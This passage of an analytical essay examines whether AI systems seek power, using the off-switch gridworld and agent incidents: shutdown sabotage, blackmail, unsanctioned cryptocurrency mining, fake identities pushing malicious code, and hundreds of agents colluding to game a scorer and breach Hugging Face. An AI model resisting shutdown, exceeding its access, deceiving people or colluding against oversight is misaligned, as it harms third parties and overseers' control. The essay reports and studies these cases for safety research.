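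Turner once accepted that the results depend on such choices but came to think that they don't. Once engineers have fixed the formats of a learning agent's observations and actions, the rest of the model follows from how the world works. Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts because dying leads to a single "game over" state. Most would favour dying at once if "game over" were an enormous number of states that look alike to us but that the agent could choose among and its rewards could distinguish. Anyone can check the agent's encoding and see that this is false for Pac-Man.

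The same reply works for a thermostat that already exists, because an engineer can check whether the frozen display is among the states its reward function can distinguish. The reply is weaker for a device that nobody has built yet. The designer still has to choose the format, and choices that seem equally reasonable can give different majorities. Predicting what future systems will tend to do therefore requires predicting their interfaces too.

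For ofer's argument to make all states equally powerful, the agent's choices must also keep adding to the blog whatever happens to the agent. If a thermostat's log stops when somebody switches the thermostat off, the log can continue in only one way from that point, while a controller that is still on can continue it in many ways. Staying on then offers more options, as it does without the log.

None of this affects the controller whose goal is a warm room. Its reward does not depend on the display or the log, so guarding is still worth 97.0 good hours and heating from the start is still worth 42.5. The modeller's choice of states can change what most reward functions favour, because it changes the set of reward functions being counted. But it cannot add a command that the controller's wiring lacks, and a controller that must be on to heat the room still depends on the switch.

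## Trial and error without a plan

The planner in the guard-the-switch calculation guarded the switch because it predicted that doing so would raise its score. A system that makes no such predictions could still learn to guard the switch if it had done so before by accident and scored well. Model-free reinforcement learning produces such systems.

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself so that actions that lead to high total reward become more likely. A model-based program also uses a world model to plan. A model-free program has no world model, though it usually stores a prediction of the total reward still to come. This prediction is only a number. If it is 38 for "step right", the program has no record of what lies to the right, so it cannot calculate how the 38 would change if somebody moved a wall.

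### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two model-free programs on a small version of the off-switch problem. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the program moves left, right, up or down. Here the program controls a robot that must cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor is an interruption tile. When the robot enters it, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the tile.

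Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12, according to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. The total rewards are therefore:

| Route | Without interruption | With interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
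| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Over the button | 38 | cannot happen | 38 |

The detour loses 4 points but removes a risk with an average loss of 71 points. It would still be worthwhile at any interruption probability above about 2.8%.

Leike and colleagues wanted a robot that ignores the button, so they added a safety score, hidden from the program, that equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 42 and the button route scores 38.

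The first program, A2C, adjusts its policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The second, Rainbow, estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Both used small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. Leike and colleagues trained each program 20 times, each time for a million steps (at least 10,000 episodes), and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

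A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow walked straight through the corridor despite the risk from the tile. Leike and colleagues report a difference of 4 in the safety score, consistent with the values 42 and 38.

A2C has no world model and never compares predicted outcomes, yet it learned to disable its own off switch, so that behaviour does not require planning. A2C could reach the button, it had a great many attempts, and somebody restarted the game after every interruption. A device that stays off for good learns nothing from being shut down, so trial and error can teach a system about its own shutdown only if the runs repeat, as they do in a simulator or in a population of similar devices.

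It is less clear that the finished network keeps the tile disabled *because* this serves its goal. If an engineer disconnected the button after training, the network would probably keep stepping on it, since the network doesn't change until training resumes. Further training would remove the detour, which now loses 4 points and achieves nothing. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the agent here is the training process, which discovered the button's use, and not the finished network.

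### Why the learning rule matters

A year earlier, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had explained theoretically why the two programs differ. Newspapers described their work as a big red button for dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy. The hard part is training a program that does not learn to avoid being switched off. Such a program is called "safely interruptible".

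Whether a program has this property depends on how it learns from what happens after an action. Two standard rules illustrate the difference. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to come after taking action a in state s, and both adjust it after each step:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. In Q-learning the maximum runs over every action available in s′, so the rule updates the estimate as if the program will take its best action next. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the program took in s′. Researchers call the first rule off-policy and the second on-policy.

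Suppose the interruption tile is three steps from the start and five from the goal, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose also that an interruption replaces every move the program chooses with "up", which runs into a wall. Moving left from the tile is then worth 50 − 5 = 45.

In an interrupted episode, the robot repeats "up" for the remaining 97 steps, so Sarsa's estimate for "up" on the tile settles at −97, leaving aside the program's own random moves. A robot that reaches the tile moves left half the time and is stuck the other half, so the tile is worth −26 on average. The three steps needed to reach it lower that to −29, and the program learns to use the button.

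Q-learning values "up" at −1 + 45 = 44, because it assumes the next move will be the best one, "left". Being on the tile is worth 45, and the whole route is worth 42, which is more than 38. Even if a Q-learner has spent thousands of episodes stuck on the tile, its rule counts each stuck step as a one-step delay.

Rainbow uses a version of Q-learning. A2C, like Sarsa, learns from the moves that actually follow. Orseau and Armstrong found that methods of this type are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

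Rainbow's indifference to interruption also depended on which moves the code logged. Leike and colleagues had to change the code so that during an interruption it logged the move that took place, "up", instead of the move Rainbow had chosen, "left". Otherwise, the logs would have contained up to 97 failed attempts to move left for every successful one, and Rainbow would have learned that moving left in the corridor rarely works.

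Rainbow therefore left the button alone because its estimates included no loss from interruption, much as a planner would if its model omitted the switch. In another of the gridworlds, the same rule harmed it. A flask of whisky on the way to the goal is worth 5 points, but drinking it makes 90% of the robot's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its rule valued the rest of the route as if the robot could still walk straight to the goal. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa rule instead, it learned to walk around the flask. So a program that learns from what actually follows its moves can learn to protect its control over them, including from an operator.

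Instead of changing the learning rule, *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes switching an interrupted robot's inputs to a simulation in which it appears to keep earning reward, so that it experiences no loss it could learn to avoid. Pausing learning during an interruption may not be enough, because an interruption that ends the trial still lowers that trial's total reward.

In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a blog post about the gridworlds, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the poor results unsurprising because nobody had designed either program to solve these problems. But A2C learned to defeat an off switch without anyone designing it to do so.

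### The same board with language models

These are early results from very small networks. Two 2026 studies gave the off-switch board to language models, but neither trained a model-free program on it from scratch, so they are not strict replications.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed four models the board as text without telling them what the symbols meant or what earned points. They cut the episodes to 50 steps.

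| Model | Average reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

With the shorter limit, the direct route earns (42 − 50)/2 = −4 on average, while the button route still earns 38. No model came near 38, so none used the button reliably. The two GPT models rarely reached the goal.

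The scores of Qwen3-235B-Thinking are about what one would expect from a robot that always takes the direct route. But its near-perfect safety score was an accident that came from misreading the board. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the letter I, which marks the interruption tile, for an item to collect. After an interruption, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

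Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the board's layout and mechanics and asked for a complete list of moves. With only a general instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude Sonnet took the 12-step route over the button. It switched to the direct route only when it was warned for each step onto the button and could write itself rules between rounds. Gemini's scores varied too much to conclude much from them, with medians of 13 or 14 and a range from 0 to 42.

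Claude Sonnet had no practice on the board when it followed the fixed instruction, so trial and error within the experiment cannot explain its choice. It may have worked out what the button was for, but it may also have seen the puzzle before, since the gridworlds had been public for more than eight years. Çağatan and Zhao withheld all explanations partly to reduce the chance that models would recognize the puzzle, and their models then failed to find the button's use.

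### A circuit that used its neighbours' radio signals

Evolutionary search is an even simpler kind of trial and error. A computer makes random changes to the designs that have scored best so far. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a famous case in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002).

They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Their hardware was a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. A computer rewired the transistors by opening and closing the switches, then scored the signal that the physical circuit produced.

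Some circuits that scored well were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They picked up oscillating signals from nearby desktop computers and amplified them to produce the output. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

Nobody had counted those signals as inputs. A parts list for the board would have included transistors, switches and tracks, and an engineer reading it would have had no reason to expect any of them to act as a radio. A part's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as its intended function, so a system may be able to sense more than its parts list shows.

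The evolved circuits only received signals, but the computers next to them were transmitting, and nobody had listed that among the computers' outputs either. Reach concerns what a system can change, so anyone who judges it from the system's intended actuators could overlook outputs like these.

What a search can exploit is limited by what it can vary and the environment it runs in. A self-tuning PID controller, for example, can vary only its three gains. Bird and Layzell's search varied physical connections, and some of those connections happened to make a receiver. In a simulation, the search could not have found the radio signals unless the programmer had included radio waves.

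For the same reason, planning would not have helped here. A planner with a world model built from the parts list would have compared many wirings and predicted no benefit from any aerial. Trial and error on real hardware tests each variant against everything in the room, including things nobody has modelled.

The circuits did not seek power in any ordinary sense. Their score depended on nearby computers staying on, and no switch setting could keep those computers on.

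### Retargetability

A2C's training and the evolution of the circuits do not reliably find optimal behaviour, so a theorem about optimal policies does not directly apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition.

A decision-making rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome in either a small set A or a larger set B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

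One example in the paper does not involve rewards. The parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns the setting that gives A into one that gives B. Each swap leads to a different setting, so B has at least five settings for each one that A has.

The general argument also relies on counting. If a swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never turns two settings into the same one, then at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If several swaps do this and their results don't overlap, the majority favouring B is larger. The argument doesn't require the rule to maximise anything or predict what will happen. Rules that pick the best outcome and rules that pick at random are both retargetable.

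To apply this to power, let A contain only "switched off" and let B contain the outcomes a system can choose among while it is on. B is larger because a system that is off can do nothing further. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds a lower limit on the strength of the tendency. The proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake.

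The result mainly requires that the system can reach the larger set and that changing the parameter can move the system into it. The paper's counterexample is a "stubborn" rule that returns A whatever the parameter is. The fixed thermostat that an electrician connected to a lock is also stubborn, because no setpoint makes it guard the switch.

Turner points out that useful training processes are often retargetable. This is plausible, because a training method that always produced the same behaviour would not be much use. If someone moved the goal on the warehouse board and trained A2C again, it would learn a different route. The finished network is much less retargetable, because it receives no reward after training stops.

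Poor exploration can keep even a training process stuck on one behavior. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on four of the other gridworlds. In one of them, a boat is supposed to race around a track, but it earns points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The models soon learned to step on and off a single tile, and never tried a full lap. In two of the other three gridworlds, giving more precise credit to individual steps did not help, because the models never tried the safe or best route and so could not respond to a reward for it.

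The theorem also allows for settings under which being off is best, and Çağatan and Zhao came across one by accident. Their smaller models had to find a goal on an island, losing 1 point per step. Walking into the water ended the episode, so it lost fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. The models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, though one run of the largest model learned to reach the real goal. Trial and error favours whatever has scored well so far, and early in training that can mean ending the episode quickly.

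### What a world model adds

Model-free learning can find the button without a world model. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system able to achieve enough different goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one in.

Two numbers describe an agent's ability. The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals it can be asked to achieve in sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its probability of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The same rule applies to every goal up to depth n.

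Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 states that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose a heater warms the room on 70% of attempts. An observer asks the agent either to flash a red light and then have at most k of the next ten attempts succeed, or to flash a green light and then have more than k succeed. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a good agent flashes green. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it flashes red. From this switch, the observer can infer that the success rate is about 0.7. An agent that couldn't tell which outcome was more likely would fail too many such goals.

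With δ = 0.1, the error bound falls with goal depth as follows:

| Goal depth n | Error bound if P = 50% | Error bound if P = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.066 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0066 |

So an agent that can pursue longer sequences of subgoals must have a more accurate model. Even an agent with a high failure rate needs an accurate one if n is large enough. But Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited depth or skill need not learn low-probability transitions. An hourly 2% chance that somebody turns off a switch could be one of them. At a depth of 101, the error for a 2% risk can be as large as the risk itself, so the agent's choices could be compatible with a world in which the risk is zero.

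A second gap concerns off switches. The theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption, because nothing the agent does afterwards can turn it back on. The theorem therefore applies only if someone always turns the agent back on after a shutdown.

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, because the bound divides by n − 1. Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, whose only goals are ones they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its choices give no bound on any transition probability. For example, suppose a myopic controller's goal is a warm room in the next step, and idling has a 10% chance of achieving it. Heating is the right choice whether its chance of success is 90% or 20%.

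A myopic agent does not need a model, though it might still contain one. The one-hour optimiser, for example, had an accurate model of the lock. A thermostat does not need a model either, since it responds to the present temperature and has a single goal. The theorem also does not imply that A2C had a model of the warehouse, because A2C learned one route to one goal and could not have followed an instruction to go anywhere else.

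Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the bound.

The paper notes that its theorem proves a model can be recovered from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent might respond to each goal out of habit, and its habits might be so extensive that an observer could reconstruct a model of the world from them.

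The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ must be below 1/2. An agent that flips a coin between the red light and the green one can meet a failure rate of 1/2 on any either-or goal, and its choices reveal nothing. Randomising also weakens the bound. At a depth of 101, with P = 50% and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to 0.12. Cifuentes also shows that the model can be recovered from a less general agent, one that handles only goals with two alternatives, provided that the agent does not randomise.

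The extension to hidden states proves less than one might hope about off switches, which a machine often cannot see. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states, and the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A thermostat's goal is of this kind, since it concerns its sensor reading. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because the proof lets it wander at random with no time limit.

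### Repeating a means and finding one

A2C and a planner differ in what they could do on a board they had never seen. If both pressed the button on the same board, an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

In another experiment, Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow to walk past a lake of lava, then moved the edge of the lake by one cell. Both programs had reached the goal in training, but on the new board A2C averaged −78.5 points and Rainbow averaged −72.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. A planner with an accurate model of the new board would have taken a slightly different route, but these programs had only learned which moves worked in training and could not work out new ones.

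The same limit applies to protective behaviour. Suppose a heating controller had learned by trial and error to guard its switch with a sliding lock, and somebody then installed it in a house where the lock was a lever. The controller would have to discover how to use the lever by accident. If that took ten particular moves in a row, with four to choose from each time, about one random attempt in a million would succeed. Each failed attempt would leave the switch exposed, and if being switched off were permanent, the search would end the first time somebody switched the controller off.

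Trial and error will keep a means it finds by chance only if that means scores noticeably better. Over 11 hours, guarding the switch was worth only 0.04 good hours more than heating throughout. A planner can calculate that difference before acting, but a learner that averaged its scores would need about 31,000 runs of each policy before the difference was twice its standard error.

Richens and colleagues make a related point about animals that must solve a new problem at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill them. Such an animal cannot rely on trial and error, so if it handles enough of these problems well, it must have learned how its world works.

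To test whether a system has found a means or is repeating one it learned, an experimenter could offer it a protective action that cannot have occurred in its training and see whether it uses the action on the first try. A positive result would still need checking, because a learned habit can carry over to anything that resembles the original. A network that had learned to step on purple tiles might step on any new purple tile, so the experimenter should also include a purple tile that does nothing.

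## Language-model agents with computer access

The programs on the warehouse board had four moves and needed thousands of episodes to learn what a button did. A language-model agent can often use an unfamiliar tool on the first attempt because it can read the instructions. Yet the model inside it outputs only tokens, which are words or parts of words, choosing one at a time from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000.

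### How text becomes action

In a chat window, the model's tokens only appear on a screen. To build an agent, engineers add a second program, called a harness, that looks for commands in the model's output. The harness runs each command on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes this cycle as an exchange over many turns, in which the model emits tokens that represent actions and the environment returns observations.

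Connecting a harness to a language model lets some of the model's outputs delete files, start programs or send messages to people. The model can produce the same strings with or without the harness. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token strings.

When an electrician connected a lock to the thermostat's spare terminal, nothing happened, because the thermostat's rule never sent a signal to that terminal. A language model can learn what many commands do from the manuals, code and forum posts in its training text, so it can use a new connection immediately.

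An agent can also gain new capabilities while it works. A thermostat cannot connect itself to a second heater, but an agent with a terminal and a network connection may be able to install software, open accounts or find a password, and each of these lets it run commands that would have failed before. It can also gain capabilities by messaging people who then do what it asks.

### Shutdown during a maths task

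In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a short series of maths problems and a simulated computer where they could run commands. Partway through, the models received a message that the machine would shut down when they requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems, sometimes even when Palisade had instructed it to comply with a shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

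Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, built a similar environment to find out why. The team ran Gemini 1,000 times in each of several versions:

| Version | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
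| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. This included Gemini's actions when it tried, as it often did, to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

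The clearer wording also worked on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, although this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

The DeepMind team attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Gemini was told to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. Its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. These doubts appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one.

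This is good evidence against a survival drive, at least in this environment. If Gemini had valued its continuation for its own sake, it should have shown some resistance to the threat to wipe and replace it. The evidence against an instrumental subgoal is much weaker. A planner that stays on only to finish its maths should stop resisting once the shutdown takes precedence over the maths, and it has no reason to resist after the maths is done. Ward and colleagues' test for intention would predict the same results for such a planner. But a model that simply follows the clearest instruction would also produce them, so they don't establish that Gemini was planning.

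If the subgoal comes from the instructions, a developer can remove it by changing them, but success depends on the wording. Palisade's clarifications reduced the resistance without ending it, and when the DeepMind team tested them in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own wording. A developer also has to foresee a conflict to write an instruction that resolves it.

Conflicting instructions can't explain every result of this kind. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company learned that a newer model was about to replace them, and learned something compromising about an executive. Most of them resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the new model had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, possibly including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests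 and suspicion of the set-up.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Unlike the shutdown experiments, which were about staying on, ROME's case concerns resources, and nobody had set out to test for it. ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which it carried out in sandboxes (closed-off environments on the training servers). Each sandbox was supposed to have its own limits on network access.

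A firewall run by Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from those servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred over multiple runs and coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had opened a channel through which an outside machine could have controlled the server, and had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency.

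According to *Let It Flow*, none of this was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks. The account does not identify specific tasks or give a rate, so it is hard to say how unusual the behaviour was.

Processors and money are the sort of resource Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, because they help with almost any goal. It is unclear whether ROME acquired them for that reason. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects", but by Everitt and colleagues' distinction it was instrumental only if mining helped ROME to complete its tasks. The developers describe no way for ROME to spend the coins and quote no reasoning that connects the coins with a task.

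ROME may instead have reproduced something from its training text. People who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and many texts describe how they do it. The matching times are strong evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but they don't show why it issued them. ROME is therefore a weaker example of power-seeking than it first appears.

### 122 runs with open internet access

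ROME's actions went beyond what its sandbox was meant to allow, whereas in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

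Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates are less precise than they appear because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. It left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

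That agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

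The false identities are a clearer example of an instrumental subgoal than ROME's coins. They gave the agent influence over people whose approval it needed, and the agent took steps to protect the identities. According to AISI, it did all this to complete its assigned task.

Flaws in the test partly explain this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into granting access). AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a fictional scenario. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

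The agents' reach came from the access AISI gave them for downloading tools. They explored their sandboxes, as agents often do, but none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the largest case, agents gained much more access than they were supposed to have. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, the flag, from a target program by using one specified flaw. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and acknowledges that its models were operating under reduced safeguards.

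Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned the software store into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. However, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

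The agents obtained working credentials, internet access, administrator rights over the software store and control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that this was usually not the main reason. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked.

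The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
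| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, the agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials comes closest to power-seeking, because both can serve many goals. The investigators paraphrased one agent as reasoning that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers.

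The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. They had inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a scorer would read their records, but OpenAI was not using one that did. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out. Having a world model therefore does not guarantee that an instrumental subgoal will be useful. Here, a mistake in the agents' world model led hundreds of them to seek access they did not need.

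The records also contain what looks like planning. One agent had prepared a risky way of interfering with the scoring. Shortly before finishing, it estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result. It then removed the interference and submitted its work. This action was consistent with its estimate, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what determines its behaviour.

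The agents did not consistently try to preserve themselves. Many ended or endangered their own runs to gather information for the others. Some had concluded that the scorer would reject them whatever they did, so they had little to lose. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Having little to lose does not explain why they helped the others. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the board.

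As at AISI, the test itself contributed to the behaviour. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation here than for the maths problems, because the instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

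Even so, the agents did not use everything they could access. One found credentials for an email account and asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test had deceived people, and AISI does not describe any similar hesitation.

### Habits learned in training

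A model could protect itself or others without working out that this would help with its task. Fortune (2026) described research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that others were present. The models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect their relatives and even strangers. The researchers also raised the possibility of a more general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires the model to plan to use the other model's survival for some further goal.

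The message board raises the same question about habit and discovery as A2C's button. The ExploitGym agents were not the first to use one. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between its agents to May, and Wijk and colleagues say it happened during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

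On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages on the old board. Agents were communicating again within a day of the first new runs. This is a little like moving the charger away from the tortoise's lamp, except that the agents found a new channel. But if training had already rewarded agents for looking for such channels, they may have been repeating a general habit.

The records of the agent that started the main board suggest that it discovered how to use the software store for messages. It first noticed that it could create entries in the store while looking for a way to cheat. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it reasoned that other agents might have similar tasks and that entry names could carry messages. It then posted a request for help. A habit learned in May might have made that idea more likely, but the agent still had to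 adapt it to the store.

### What varying the access would reveal

The assigned tasks called for a few maths problems to be solved, a piece of working code, one item of protected data and one flag. An agent can finish each of these tasks, and none is more ambitious than keeping a room at 20 °C. The agents differ from a thermostat most obviously in the actions they could take to complete their tasks.

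To isolate the effect of access, an experimenter would have to run the same model on the same task and vary only its tools or permissions. None of these investigations made that comparison. The DeepMind team came closest to a controlled experiment, but it varied the instructions and the shutdown timing, while Gemini had the same commands available throughout.

AISI's test did nearly the opposite by giving seven models the same open internet access. Five of them took no unsanctioned action, so access alone was not enough to cause it. The difference between the models is harder to interpret, because the faulty prompts may not have affected them all equally and some runs had accounts left over from earlier runs.

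The Hugging Face incident did include an unplanned change in access. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it and posted it on the board. Participation in the attack then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. OpenAI had not given them new instructions, so the new access probably contributed to the increase. But new agents were also arriving and existing ones were urging others to join, which may explain part of it. Some increase was also to be expected, because agents can't take part in a break-in until there is a way in.

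A planned experiment would have to avoid the same trivial result. A model that cannot alter a shutdown script will never alter it, just as the thermostat with two commands never guards its switch. The experimenter would learn more by locking the script, telling the model, and recording what it does next. If the model goes back to its maths, permission to alter the script had made the difference. If it looks for another way to keep the machine running, the experimenter can no longer treat access as a fixed part of the set-up, because the model is planning ways to gain more of it.

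## Whether goals, planning or reach is the precondition

None of the studies of language-model agents varied only the agents' access, so deciding whether goals, planning or reach is the precondition still depends partly on argument. Carlsmith listed conditions for dangerous power-seeking in 2021 and wrote a more detailed list in 2025.

### Carlsmith's two lists

The 2021 argument concerns AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen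 if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

A thermostat has none of these properties, but not all of them are necessary for power-seeking. Carlsmith included advanced capability because he wanted to identify systems whose power-seeking could threaten humanity. The room controller guarded its switch even though it could only heat a room and move a lock, and its strategic awareness was limited to that switch.

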